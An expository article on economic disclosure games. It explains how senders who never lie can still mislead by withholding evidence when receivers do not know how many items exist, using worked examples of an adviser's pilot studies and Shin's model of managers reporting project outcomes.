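# Selective disclosure by truthful senders when the amount of evidence is unknown

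## What a truthful sender can hide when the total is unknown

Selective disclosure means showing an audience only part of one's evidence, chosen for its effect. Unlike in lying, every item shown is genuine. Economists study it with disclosure games (also called "persuasion games" or "evidence games"), models that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom introduced around 1980. Economists have since applied them to company accounts, criminal trials, advertising and the press.

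In the founding result, an audience that knows how much evidence exists can get the sender to disclose all of it by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. The result fails when the audience does not know the total, because it cannot tell a suppressed item from one that never existed.

### The adviser and his file

A school district is deciding how many licences to buy for a reading program. An adviser who earns a commission on each licence has a file of pilot studies from schools that tried the program, and he shows some of them to the district's purchasing officer. The adviser is the sender, the party who holds evidence and wants a certain decision, and the officer is the receiver, who decides after seeing what he shows. Each study is a verifiable item, meaning that he can show or withhold it but cannot forge or alter it, because she can call the school to check. The studies in the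 file are his pool, and N is their number. She wants the purchase to fit the program's true quality, while he wants her to buy as much as possible, whatever the quality.

A rule against false statements still lets an adviser withhold information. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman may report any set of possibilities that contains the truth. If a program scored 7, he can say that it scored exactly 7, say that it scored at least 5, or say nothing, which excludes no possibility. All three reports are truthful, but the buyer learns much more from some than from others. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know which other charts the salesman left out.

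The officer can check whether the sender has said anything false by taking one statement at a time, but to check whether the sender has left out anything relevant, she would have to see the whole file, or at least know how thick it is.

If the officer takes the studies on her desk to be all there are, she holds the face-value belief. A more careful officer corrects for the adviser's motives, and a careful adviser anticipates the correction. Economists therefore look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no one gains by changing strategy and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. With hard evidence, the receiver must also rule out any situation in which the sender could not have made the report, even if she never expected that report. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) states this condition formally.

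### Three studies, and she knows there are three

In this example, the file holds three studies, the officer knows this, and the adviser can show all of them. Each study has a grade of 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently of the other studies. The program's quality is the average of the three grades.

A trusting officer counts a missing study as an average one, a 1. The adviser then gains by dropping every 0 and loses nothing by dropping the 1s. But if he drops both, the missing studies average 0.5, and an officer who understands his habits will count each of them as 0.5. Dropping a 1 now hurts him, because it counts as 0.5 instead of 1, so he shows his 1s as well as his 2s. The only studies still missing are 0s, so she counts a missing study as 0. Hiding a study then gains him nothing, and she knows the grade of every study in the file whether he hands it over or not.

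Suppose an adviser has grades 2, 2 and 0 and shows only the two 2s. The face-value belief is 2. The officer counts three places, fills the empty one with a 0 and gets 4/3, the true average.

This is the unraveling argument, in which a receiver treats silence as the worst news, so every sender except the worst prefers to disclose. Smith illustrates it in the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 discloses too. The silent average then falls to 2.45, and the process continues to the bottom of the scale.

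Milgrom's own proof skips the steps. The adviser could always hand over everything, so in equilibrium his report must bring the officer's estimate at least up to the true value of his file. An officer who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so she can overestimate some files only if she underestimates others. Since she never underestimates, her estimate must equal the true value of every file.

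The argument depends on several premises. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists known ways it can fail, including disclosure costs and a sender whose direction of bias depends on what he knows. Shishkin and colleagues add that the receiver must be able to adjust her action finely. If the district can only buy the full package or nothing, a slightly better estimate may not change its decision, so an adviser with middling studies may have no reason to distinguish himself from one with poor studies. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, say that a single interested party can be enough if the receiver is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables. In the laboratory, however, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, saw senders hide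 bad items even where unraveling should apply.

### The step that fails

Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes the buyer can verify facts about the product and also a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one could drop this second assumption by making N a random number that nobody can verify, but he did not explore the idea.

Suppose the adviser's file holds either two studies (probability 1/3) or three (probability 2/3), and only he knows which. The officer receives two studies, both graded 2. In the earlier argument, she knew a study was missing and assumed its grade was 0. Now she does not know whether one is missing. An adviser with only two studies cannot prove that there is no third, because each study shows only what one school found. An adviser with grades 2, 2 and 0 can hand over the same two grades and withhold the 0.

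Her best estimate takes both advisers into account. If an adviser with three studies drops a 0 whenever he has one, the arithmetic is short:

- a complete file of two 2s has probability 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27;
- a file of 2, 2 and 0, in any order, has probability 2/3 × 3/27 = 2/27.

Two in three such reports are therefore incomplete, and the officer's estimate is (2 + 4/3 + 4/3) / 3 = 14/9, or about 1.56. The adviser with the hidden 0 would get only 4/3 by showing everything, so he goes on hiding it. An adviser with 2, 2 and 1 still shows all three, since 5/3 is more than 14/9. The officer is right on average, but she cannot tell the complete reports from the incomplete ones. As a result, she rates the adviser with nothing to hide 0.44 below his true value and the adviser hiding a 0, who turns up twice as often, 0.22 above his.

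More generally, full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium here. Shin's (2006) *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* models a manager whose firm runs a fixed number of independent projects. He knows how some of them turned out, but investors do not know how many outcomes he has seen. Suppose that each success doubles the firm's value, each failure leaves it unchanged, and the two are equally likely. A project with no known outcome then multiplies the expected value by 1.5. Suppose also that there are three projects and the manager has seen one success and one failure. If investors believe that he always discloses everything, they respond to a full report by pricing the firm at 2 × 1.5 = 3 times its starting value. If he leaves out the failure, they assume that project is still running and price the firm at 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 times its starting value. So if investors expect full disclosure, he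 has a reason to hide the failure.

In Rappoport's model, a sender can imitate another if he holds all of the other's evidence, since he can withhold the rest. A sender with three pieces of evidence can therefore pass for one with two, but not the reverse. Rappoport then compares receivers with different beliefs about how much evidence the sender holds. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, one who thinks larger amounts are relatively more likely responds less favorably to every possible report, whatever her preferences and whatever the evidence is worth. A sender therefore always prefers to be thought to hold little evidence. Rappoport illustrates this with the "CSI effect" from research on juries, in which jurors who know more about forensic methods are less likely to convict on the same evidence because they know of more tests the prosecutor might have run.

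### An unknown pool is not a reporting limit

Three different conditions can leave the officer with less than the whole file, and they are easily confused. She may be unsure whether the adviser has any studies at all. She may know that he has some but not how many. Or she may know the exact number, N, while he can show at most K of them, where K is the reporting limit.

Milgrom treated the reporting limit as a separate problem. His buyer can take in only k of the N observations, and he found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose the adviser again has three studies and the officer knows this, but he can show her only one. He shows his best. If it is a 2, she cannot assume that the two missing studies are 0s, because the limit would have made an adviser with three 2s send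 the same report. The average grade across all files whose best grade is 2 is about 1.21, well below the face value of 2 and well above the 2/3 that she would reach by assuming the worst.

This adviser has not concealed anything in the strict sense, because concealment means showing fewer items than one could, and he filled the only place he had. Farina and colleagues treat choosing the best items for a limited number of places as a separate distortion, which they call selection. When the receiver does not know N and the sender can show everything, telling her N is enough to prevent concealment. Gao (2022) notes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that if both sides know the amount of data, the game becomes the one that Grossman and Milgrom studied, and unraveling follows. When a reporting limit is the obstacle, the receiver may already know N, and knowing it only helps her discount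 what she sees.

Real cases often combine limited space with an unknown total. A journalist has limited column space, and her readers do not know how many stories she passed over. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications the receiver does not know N. They fixed N in their experiment so that mistaken beliefs about it could not explain the results. They also extended their theory to a case where only the sender knows N, with two states, two kinds of signal and room for one item, and their main comparisons still held.

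### The smallest case: one study or none

In the simplest version of the problem, the sender has at most one item of evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would cost their firms nothing. One answer is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this answer. Investors who hear nothing do not know whether the manager is uninformed or has bad news, so disclosure is only partial.

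Suppose the adviser has one study with probability 1/2 and none otherwise. The study reveals the program's quality x exactly, and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without a study, he can only stay silent, and he cannot prove that he has none. The officer buys more when her estimate of x is higher.

An adviser with a study shows it if x is higher than the estimate she forms on hearing nothing. That gives a threshold T, and at the threshold he is indifferent, so T must equal her estimate after silence. Silence has two sources. With weight 1/2 there is no study, and expected quality is 1/2. With weight T/2 there is a study below the threshold, and expected quality is T/2. Therefore

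T = (1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive root is T = √2 − 1, about 0.41. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates Jung and Kwon's general threshold condition, which reduces to the same quadratic for these numbers.

In this case, unraveling stops early. If the officer at first reads silence as average, 0.5, advisers with studies below 0.5 stay silent, so the correct estimate after silence is 0.417. Advisers with studies between 0.417 and 0.5 then disclose them, which lowers the estimate to 0.414, where it stays. Had she known that the adviser held a study, the estimate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, and on towards zero. It stops at 0.414 because some silent advisers have no study, and the officer can't tell them from those with bad ones. An adviser whose study puts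 quality at 0.1 therefore gets an estimate of 0.41. So does an adviser with no study, who would get 0.5 if the officer knew he had none. The officer meets silence about 71 percent of the time, and in roughly three out of ten of those cases the adviser is withholding a bad study.

For a general probability p that the adviser has nothing, the same algebra gives T = √p / (1 + √p). The threshold shrinks slowly as p falls. It is still 0.24 at p = 0.1 and 0.09 at p = 0.01, so even when the chance that the adviser has nothing is only 1 percent, he can hide the worst 9 percent of studies. Smith proves that any continuous distribution on an interval has exactly one such threshold, which lies below the average quality and rises with p. Similarly, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) notes that, for a given threshold, the sender's silence reflects concealment more when he is more likely to be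 informed.

How well this model fits actual firms depends on whether they can believably claim to have no information. Smith thinks they can for drug trials, because outsiders do not know when results arrive, but doubts it for earnings guidance, because a firm is unlikely to know nothing about its own earnings. Managers also announce bad news more often than the model allows. Bertomeu and colleagues find many negative surprises in management forecasts, which they explain by disclosure costs that vary across firms and are known only to the manager. Dye's model is the special case where the cost is either zero or infinite.

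Jung and Kwon noticed one situation in which a manager's earlier silence is later exposed. If investors learn bad news from another source, they value a silent firm less, and the manager may then disclose information to show that matters are less bad than they fear. The disclosure also reveals that he had the information all along.

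## How the number of available items changes what one favorable item proves

An adviser who can show only one study shows his best, and how good it looks depends partly on how many he had to choose from. A reading program that fails in most schools will still succeed in a few, so an adviser with many studies can probably find a favorable one. The officer therefore needs some idea of N, the number of studies the adviser has, before she can judge a favorable study, and she should give the same study less weight as N grows.

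### Why the sender shows his best items

Milgrom's equilibrium, in which the salesman reports his K best items, exists for any reporting limit K. His proof assumes that the items are independent given the product's quality, and that a higher grade always shifts the odds towards higher quality (the monotone likelihood ratio property).

The salesman's buyer interprets every report skeptically. She takes a vague claim at its lowest value, so "at least a 5" counts as a 5. She assumes that the items he left out are no better than the worst one he reported, and if he reports fewer than K, she assumes they all have the lowest possible grade. Replacing a reported item with a better one can then help him by raising the grade she sees, and it may also raise the highest grade she considers possible for the rest. He can do no better than report his K highest items, and when he does, her assumption about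 the others is correct.

Farina and colleagues needed a new proof for their version, in which grades come from a short list, several items can tie, and the receiver does not know where in the file the items came from. They also point out other equilibria. In some, the sender shows fewer than K items, and in others his choice depends on what he knows about the true state. Most of the literature concentrates on the equilibrium in which he shows the K best items, because it is the only one in which the receiver always responds more favorably to more favorable evidence.

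### One favorable study from a file of N

Suppose a program is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each study comes out favorable with probability 0.6 if the program is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The adviser has N studies but can show only one, and the officer knows N. He shows a favorable study if he has one. If he has none, he shows an unfavorable study or nothing, and she draws the same conclusion either way.

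With N = 1, a favorable study is twice as likely to come from a good program as from a bad one, so the officer's belief that the program is good rises from 0.5 to 0.667. With N = 5, the adviser fails to find a favorable study only if all five went badly. For a bad program, that happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so he has something favorable to show in the other 83 percent of cases. For a good program the figure is 99 percent. The favorable study is now only 1.19 times as likely to come from a good program, and her belief rises only to 0.543. In general, her belief after a favorable study is

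(1 − 0.4ᴺ) / [(1 − 0.4ᴺ) + (1 − 0.7ᴺ)].

| Studies in the file (N) | Chance of a favorable study, good program | Chance of a favorable study, bad program | Belief after a favorable study | Belief after none | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.622 | 0.246 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.28 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.507 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
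| 20 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |

When the adviser has twenty studies to choose from, a favorable one barely changes her belief about whether the program is good, because an adviser selling a bad program would almost certainly have had one like it. The study is as genuine as it was with N = 1, and the school will confirm it if she calls.

Farina and colleagues prove that this decline is general. For a fixed K, the receiver's response to any given report falls as N rises, because a larger pool makes the sender's best K items look better whatever the true state is. They also tested this prediction in the laboratory. An officer who takes the study at face value holds a belief of 0.667 whatever N is. That belief is correct when N is 1, but too high by 0.12 when N is 5 and by 0.17 when N is 20.

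### Imitation and revelation

The last column of the table shows informativeness, which is the correlation between the true state and the receiver's action, here the officer's belief. Informativeness rises from 0.30 to 0.35 when the adviser gets a second study to choose from, and falls after that. So the officer learns more when the adviser picks the better of two studies than when he has only one, even though she believes each favorable study less.

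Farina and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposed effects, both of which grow with the number of available items, N. The imitation effect is that a sender in a bad state can more easily produce the report that a sender in a good state would produce. In the example, the share of bad programs with a favorable study to show rises from 30 percent at N = 1 to 51 percent at N = 2 and 83 percent at N = 5. The revelation effect is that having nothing favorable to show becomes stronger evidence of a bad state. One unfavorable study could easily come from a good program, but several are less likely to. The officer's belief that the program is good is 0.364 after one unfavorable study, 0.246 after two, and 0.057 after five.

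When N rises from 1 to 2, revelation is the stronger effect. The officer hears bad news in about a third of cases instead of just over half, but the news is much worse. As N grows further, bad news becomes too rare to be of much use. With five studies she hears it in 9 percent of cases. With twenty it would be almost conclusive, but she hears it only about once in 2,500 cases. Farina and colleagues show that for any fixed K, informativeness falls to zero as N grows, provided every grade is possible in every state.

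The correlation is a summary, and officers facing different decisions would rank the pool sizes differently. Suppose one officer buys only if her belief is at least 0.6. A favorable study persuades her when N is 1 or 2 but never when N is 5, so five studies are useless to her. A second officer buys unless her belief falls below 0.2. With one or two studies, she buys whatever the adviser does. She benefits from having five because she then refuses in the 9 percent of cases where he has nothing favorable, and about 94 percent of those refusals are correct.

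Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) found something similar in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, which models clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. In one version, a researcher who wants a treatment approved chooses whom to test using private knowledge of where it works best. This harms a demanding evaluator but can help one who rejects only on strongly negative evidence, because a bad result from a hand-picked sample is especially convincing evidence against the treatment.

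Having more items to choose from can also hurt the sender. The officer who needs a belief of 0.6 to buy does so 45 percent of the time when the adviser has one study, and never when he has five. An adviser with five studies would therefore like to discard four before looking at them, if the officer could see him do it.

Giving the adviser more room to report always helps the officer when N is fixed, because his best K + 1 items include his best K. Suppose he has twenty studies and room for nine. About 94 percent of good programs have at least nine favorable studies out of twenty, compared with 11 percent of bad ones. Nine favorable studies therefore raise her belief that the program is good to 0.89, whereas one favorable study from the same file leaves it at 0.50. She must still discount the nine heavily, because as the best of twenty they are only about 8 times as likely to come from a good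 program as from a bad one, compared with 512 times if they were the whole file.

### How much choice to allow

If the officer can set rules for the adviser, she has to decide how much choice to leave him. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied this problem for a party who can verifiably disclose some but not all of his information. They showed that limiting his choice can, under certain circumstances, make his disclosures more informative and so improve the decisions based on them. Farina and colleagues credit them with showing earlier that, with two possible grades and room for one item, informativeness need not move in one direction as N grows.

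In the reading example, informativeness is 0.02 when the adviser chooses freely from twenty studies. It rises to 0.35 if the officer names two schools in advance and tells him to report on one of them, but only to 0.30 if she names a single school. The best rule leaves him some choice because she then also learns something about the school he passes over. If he shows an unfavorable study, she knows that the other school's study went badly too, but if he shows a favorable one, she learns little about the other school.

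Naming the schools also means that the officer no longer needs to know how many studies the sender has, because she has fixed the set he may choose from. This works only if she knows that he has a study from each school she names. If one of them may never have run a pilot, he can withhold a bad study from that school as though none existed. She then faces an unknown total again, though only among the schools she named.

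### When selection makes evidence more informative

In the example, a study has only two outcomes, so the adviser soon has the best possible result and extra studies cannot improve on it. The effect of extra studies can be very different when scores are finely graded. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked when a receiver learns more from the highest of N scores than from one score picked at random. In their main case, each score is the true quality plus an independent error, or luck. The receiver knows N and how luck is distributed, so she can correct for the boost from selection. How much she learns depends on how much uncertainty remains after that correction.

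If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of twenty scores is on average 1.87 above the true quality, so the officer subtracts 1.87. The best score has a standard deviation of only 0.53, compared with 1 for a random score, so the adviser's pick is roughly as informative to her as the average of three or four studies chosen at random. Selection helps her because very high scores are rare under normal luck, which keeps the best of twenty in a narrow range. If luck instead follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, outliers are more common and their size is harder to predict. The standard deviation of the best score then rises to 1.12 for two studies and 1.26 for twenty, so selection harms her.

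The exact condition depends on F(ε), the probability that luck is no greater than ε. When K = 1, a larger N helps the receiver if −log F is logconcave and harms her if it is logconvex. The function −log F falls towards zero as ε rises, and its proportional rate of decline increases if it is logconcave and decreases if it is logconvex. The highest of N draws is no greater than ε with probability F(ε)^N, so selection multiplies −log F by N and moves every percentile of the score to the right. If the proportional rate of decline is higher at a percentile's new position, scores cluster more tightly around it and the receiver can infer quality more precisely.

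Normal and logistic luck meet the condition for selection to help, and exponential luck meets the condition for it to harm. The Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)), is the borderline case because its rate of decline is constant. Choosing the best of N Gumbel draws adds log N to the score without changing the shape of the distribution, so the receiver subtracts log N and is exactly as well informed as without selection.

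These results are stronger than a comparison of correlations because they hold for any decision in which higher quality calls for a higher action, whatever the receiver loses from errors. When the sender can show several items, Di Tillio and colleagues need a somewhat stricter condition, on the ratio of the density of luck to F. The normal, logistic and exponential cases still give the same results.

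Some distributions satisfy neither condition, and the answer then depends on the decision. For example, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in the 2017 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* that if luck is uniform, picking the better of two scores helps a receiver who worries mainly about accepting something bad and harms one who worries mainly about rejecting something good. The yes-or-no example had the reverse result, with the lenient officer gaining. A uniform score has a ceiling that depends on quality, so a very high score rules out a bad program, whereas a favorable yes-or-no study does not.

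The difference is greatest when N is very large. The officer ends up learning nothing in the reading example, but with normal luck she ends up learning the true quality exactly from a single study. The 2021 paper shows that this happens whenever the hazard rate of luck (its density at ε divided by the probability of exceeding ε) grows without limit, or equivalently, whenever a high enough score can be arbitrarily strong evidence of high quality. With normal luck, a larger file produces ever higher scores, which are ever stronger evidence. In the reading example, the strongest study is only twice as likely under a good program, and with enough studies both kinds of program produce one. Even with normal luck, convergence is very slow, and the standard deviation of the best score is still 0.43 with a hundred studies. Logistic luck falls in between, as a larger file always helps but never reveals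 quality completely.

So showing the best of N items can help or harm the receiver, depending on how often chance alone produces an extreme result. A rule that forces the sender to report a random item protects her in the exponential case but gives her less information in the normal one. If luck is distributed symmetrically, as it often is, selection cannot harm her in every decision. The proof uses the fact that a sender can produce one random draw by taking two and tossing a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower. Telling the receiver how the coin fell can only help her, so showing the higher and showing the lower cannot both be harmful in every decision. With symmetric luck the two are mirror images, so neither is harmful in every decision.

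Some institutions use this kind of selection on purpose. Di Tillio and colleagues mention first-year microeconomics exams at Bocconi University, in which students answer four of five questions. The examiner knows N because she wrote all five questions. If performance varies across questions in the right way, she may learn more about ability from answers to four questions the student chose than from answers to four picked at random.

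### When only the adviser knows N

Milgrom's equilibrium, the numbers in the table and the theorems on luck all assume that the receiver knows N, the number of available items, and can correct for it. The purchasing officer did not write the file, so she may not know N. In that case, she can only make an average correction across the values N might take.

Suppose that the adviser in the yes-or-no example has either one study or twenty, with equal probability, and only he knows which. He still shows a favorable study if he has one. Averaged over the two file sizes, he has one with probability 0.80 if the program is good and about 0.65 if it is bad. After seeing a favorable study, the officer therefore believes the program is good with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65), or about 0.55. If she knew the file size, her belief would be 0.667 for one study and 0.500 for twenty, so she trusts an adviser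 with one study too little and an adviser with twenty too much. About 69 percent of the favorable studies she sees come from files of twenty, because an adviser with that many studies almost always has a favorable one to show.

These errors can change decisions. An officer whose threshold for buying is 0.6 turns away the adviser with one study, though she would have bought if he could have proved he had no others. If her threshold is 0.52, she accepts a study she would have ignored if she had seen the file it came from.

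Bad news is also much weaker evidence than it would be if the officer knew it came from a large pool. If she knew that an adviser had twenty failures, her belief should be close to zero. But almost all advisers with nothing favorable to show have only one study, so her belief stays at 0.36. Over all cases, informativeness is about 0.17. It would be 0.21 if she knew N each time, because she would rely on the single studies and disregard those picked from twenty.

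A small doubt about how many studies exist only slightly weakens a favorable study as evidence. If the chance that there are twenty studies is 10 percent instead of 50, a favorable study brings the receiver's belief to 0.63, not far below 0.667.

Enough uncertainty about the number of studies can undo the gains from selection. When luck is normally distributed, knowing that the adviser picked from twenty studies cuts the standard deviation of the officer's error from 1 to 0.53. Now suppose again that the file holds one study or twenty, with equal probability, and that she has no prior view of the program's quality. She does not know whether to subtract nothing or 1.87 from the reported result. The standard deviation of her error is about 1.23, which is larger than if she knew that N was 1 or knew that it was 20, so she would do better with one study drawn at random.

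Di Tillio and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that the receiver can still benefit from selection when she is slightly uncertain about N, but that greater uncertainty tends to harm her. They note that this is clearest in the Gumbel case, where selection is harmless if she knows N, but any uncertainty about N makes her strictly worse off. They leave a full account of uncertain selection open.

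A receiver may also be sure about N but wrong. Di Tillio and colleagues consider an evaluator who expects one random score when the sender has picked the better of two. If the random part of the score is symmetric and she was undecided beforehand, her mistake does not make her worse off on average, because the loss from accepting more bad proposals equals the gain from accepting more good ones. But as the true N grows, she ends up accepting every proposal and does no better than if she had seen no evidence.

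A receiver who cannot see the pool may still be able to infer its size. In another of their models, the sender secretly chooses how many items to collect and pays for each, and the receiver pays for each item she reads. If she knows his costs and aims, she can predict how many he will collect. When collecting is cheap enough and luck has an unbounded hazard rate, she does better reading the one item he picks than any number of random ones, because he pays most of the cost of gathering evidence. If luck instead follows a Gumbel distribution, his extra spending is wasted, because she expects the larger pool and subtracts its whole effect. The officer could reason this way if she knew what a pilot study costs the adviser and how much he earns on each licence. If she knows neither, she has to guess the size of his file.

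## Reports that show every success and hide every failure

When the purchasing officer does not know the size of the adviser's file, the number of favorable studies she receives helps her estimate it. An adviser who hands over six favorable studies has at least six and has probably collected some unfavorable ones too. Each favorable study is therefore evidence for the program and also evidence that the file is large.

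Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, formalized this inference in a model that he restated and extended in his 2006 paper on price drift. The earlier example of a manager with three projects is a special case. The firm runs N independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r, and investors know N. Before reporting, the manager learns each project's outcome with probability θ (theta), so he may know anywhere from none to all N of the outcomes, and he can report every outcome he knows. Each success multiplies the firm's final value by a factor u > 1, and a failure leaves the value unchanged. Investors set the price at the expected final value given his report, and he wants that price to be as high as possible.

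### Why he hides the failures

Full disclosure is not an equilibrium in the three-project example, and the same holds for any numbers. If investors believed every report was complete, each failure the manager left out would multiply the price by 1 + r(u − 1), which is more than 1.

Shin studies the opposite extreme, an equilibrium in which the manager shows every success and no failures. He calls this the sanitization strategy. When investors know θ, two conditions keep the manager to it. The first is that showing another success must raise the price. It does, because a proven success multiplies the estimate by u, while an undisclosed project multiplies it by less. The second is that showing a failure must not raise the price. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what investors would believe after seeing a failure, since the manager never shows one in this equilibrium. Shin assumes they would conclude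 that the manager knows every outcome and that all the projects he has not shown to be successes have failed. The price would then be the lowest that his successes allow. This belief is pessimistic but consistent with the evidence, because a manager in that position could have sent the report.

### The chance that an undisclosed project succeeds

Suppose that r is 0.5, θ is 0.6 and there are 100 projects. The manager sees 60 outcomes, shows the 30 successes and hides the 30 failures. Of the 40 projects whose outcomes he has not seen, 20 will succeed. Investors therefore see no outcome for 70 projects, of which 20 will succeed, so to them each has a 20/70, or 0.286, chance of success.

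In general, a project succeeds without the manager having seen it with probability r − θr, and he leaves a project undisclosed with probability 1 − θr. Dividing gives

q = (r − θr) / (1 − θr),

where q is the chance that an undisclosed project succeeds. Because the projects are independent, investors can apply q to each undisclosed project separately, without working out how many failures the manager is hiding. If he shows s successes, the expected total is s + (N − s)q.

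With five projects and two successes shown, the careful investor expects a total of 2 + 3 × 0.286, or 2.86 successes. An investor with the face-value belief would assume the manager had seen only those two successes, give each of the other three projects an even chance, and expect 3.5. She would usually be wrong about what the manager had seen, since 81 percent of managers who show two successes are hiding at least one failure. The careful investor's estimate is right only on average, since the correct expectation is 3.5 for a manager who has seen nothing else and 2 for one who has seen the other three projects fail.

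A report that contains only successes can also be bad news. Before the manager speaks, investors expect 2.5 successes in total. If he shows just one, their estimate falls to 2.14, because a manager who sees 60 percent of outcomes has 1.5 successes to show on average.

As θ approaches 1, q falls to zero and investors assume the worst about every undisclosed project, which is the unraveling result. As θ approaches 0, q rises to r and the face-value belief becomes correct. Between these limits, investors discount disclosures as well as silence. In Dye's model, the manager has either one study or none, so disclosing it reveals everything he knows, and the audience is skeptical only when he says nothing. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on disclosure, Jiang gives this as the reason for moving to models like Shin's, in which an informed manager may still know only part of the firm's value.

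### When investors do not know how much he has seen

Until now, investors have known θ, so they could learn nothing from a report about how well informed the manager is in general. Now suppose θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and r is still 0.5. A poorly informed manager shows each project as a success with probability 0.1, and a well-informed one with probability 0.4. The number of successes in the report is now evidence about θ. The table compares this case with one in which investors know θ is 0.5. In both, the manager shows all his successes and no failures.

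| Successes shown | Expected total, θ = 0.5 | Expected hidden failures, θ = 0.5 | Chance that θ is 0.8 | Expected hidden failures, θ = 0.2 or 0.8 | Expected total, θ = 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 1.43 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.71 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 4.17 |
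| 5 | 5.00 | 0 | over 0.99 | 0 | 5.00 |

When investors know that θ is 0.5, every success adds 0.67 to the expected total. It also lowers the expected number of hidden failures, because one fewer project could be a hidden failure. When θ may be 0.2 or 0.8, the first success adds only 0.23. It would have added 0.59 if investors had not changed their opinion of the manager. But the success raises the chance that he is well informed from 0.12 to 0.44, and a well-informed manager who shows only one success out of five has probably seen several failures. This change in opinion reduces the gain by 0.36. The expected number of hidden failures rises from 0.88 to 1.43 after the first success and to 1.71 after the second.

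By the third success, investors are nearly certain that θ is 0.8, and each further success adds 0.7 or more. Uncertainty about θ therefore mainly reduces the value of the first few successes. It also makes silence less damaging. A manager who shows nothing gets 2.06 instead of 1.67, because he has probably seen very little.

If the possible values of θ are far enough apart, an extra success can lower investors' estimate. Suppose there are ten projects and θ is either 0.05 or 0.95, again with equal probability. A manager who shows one success is probably poorly informed, since a well-informed one would usually have more to show. Investors then expect 5.12 successes in total. A manager who shows two is probably well informed, so investors conclude that most of the other eight projects have failed, and their estimate falls to 3.37. If each success doubles the firm's value, the price falls from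 about 67 to about 31. A manager with two successes would therefore hide one, and sanitization is no longer an equilibrium.

Shin recognized this danger. He says sanitization still holds if θ can vary only within a sufficiently narrow range, but he cannot guarantee it otherwise. A manager who knows little might hold back a success to show that he knows little and so escape the discount that investors apply to well-informed managers. Better-informed managers might then imitate him. In 2006 Shin left open whether anyone could construct a case in which sanitization fails. The ten-project example is such a case in the version with a single report.

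Under sanitization, a manager can decide about each outcome separately, showing successes and hiding failures. Rappoport notes that this independence does not hold for evidence in general. In the ten-project example, whether to show a success depends on how many other successes the manager has.

### Prices after good and bad reports

Shin developed the model to explain how share prices move around company announcements. In the 2003 paper, Shin predicts that returns vary more after a poor report than after a good one. Each success the manager shows reveals the outcome of one project, so a poor report leaves more outcomes uncertain. In an example with five projects, r is 0.5, θ is 0.6 and the value doubles with each success. The standard deviation of the return from the report to the final outcome is then 89 percent if the manager shows no successes, 65 percent if he shows two and 35 percent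 if he shows four.

Investors who dislike risk pay less for shares with a more uncertain future, so those shares earn more on average. Returns therefore tend to be higher after poor reports than after good ones. Shin connects the prediction about variance to the "leverage effect", Fisher Black's observation in 1976 that a stock becomes more volatile after its price falls. He also cites Rogers, Schrand and Verrecchia, who found that strategic disclosure accounts for part of that effect.

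For up to a year, however, shares of firms with good earnings news usually keep outperforming, and much of the further rise comes at later earnings announcements. Reversals appear only over three to five years. Bernard and Thomas argued in 1990 that changing risk was an unlikely explanation for this continued rise, because a firm with good news would have to become riskier around each of its next three announcements and then less risky around the fourth.

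Shin's 2006 paper answers them by letting investors learn about θ. The manager now reports repeatedly, and θ is the rate at which he learns outcomes between reports. Shin also takes a limit in which there are very many projects, each with a very small chance of success, and λ is the expected total number of successes. In this limit, the remaining uncertainty no longer depends on how many successes the manager has shown, so the 2003 effect disappears. The number of new successes in the next report follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance λθ. If a firm has a high θ, its next announcement is therefore riskier for shareholders, but less uncertainty remains afterward. Investors demand a higher return from such a firm until the next report and a lower one over the long run.

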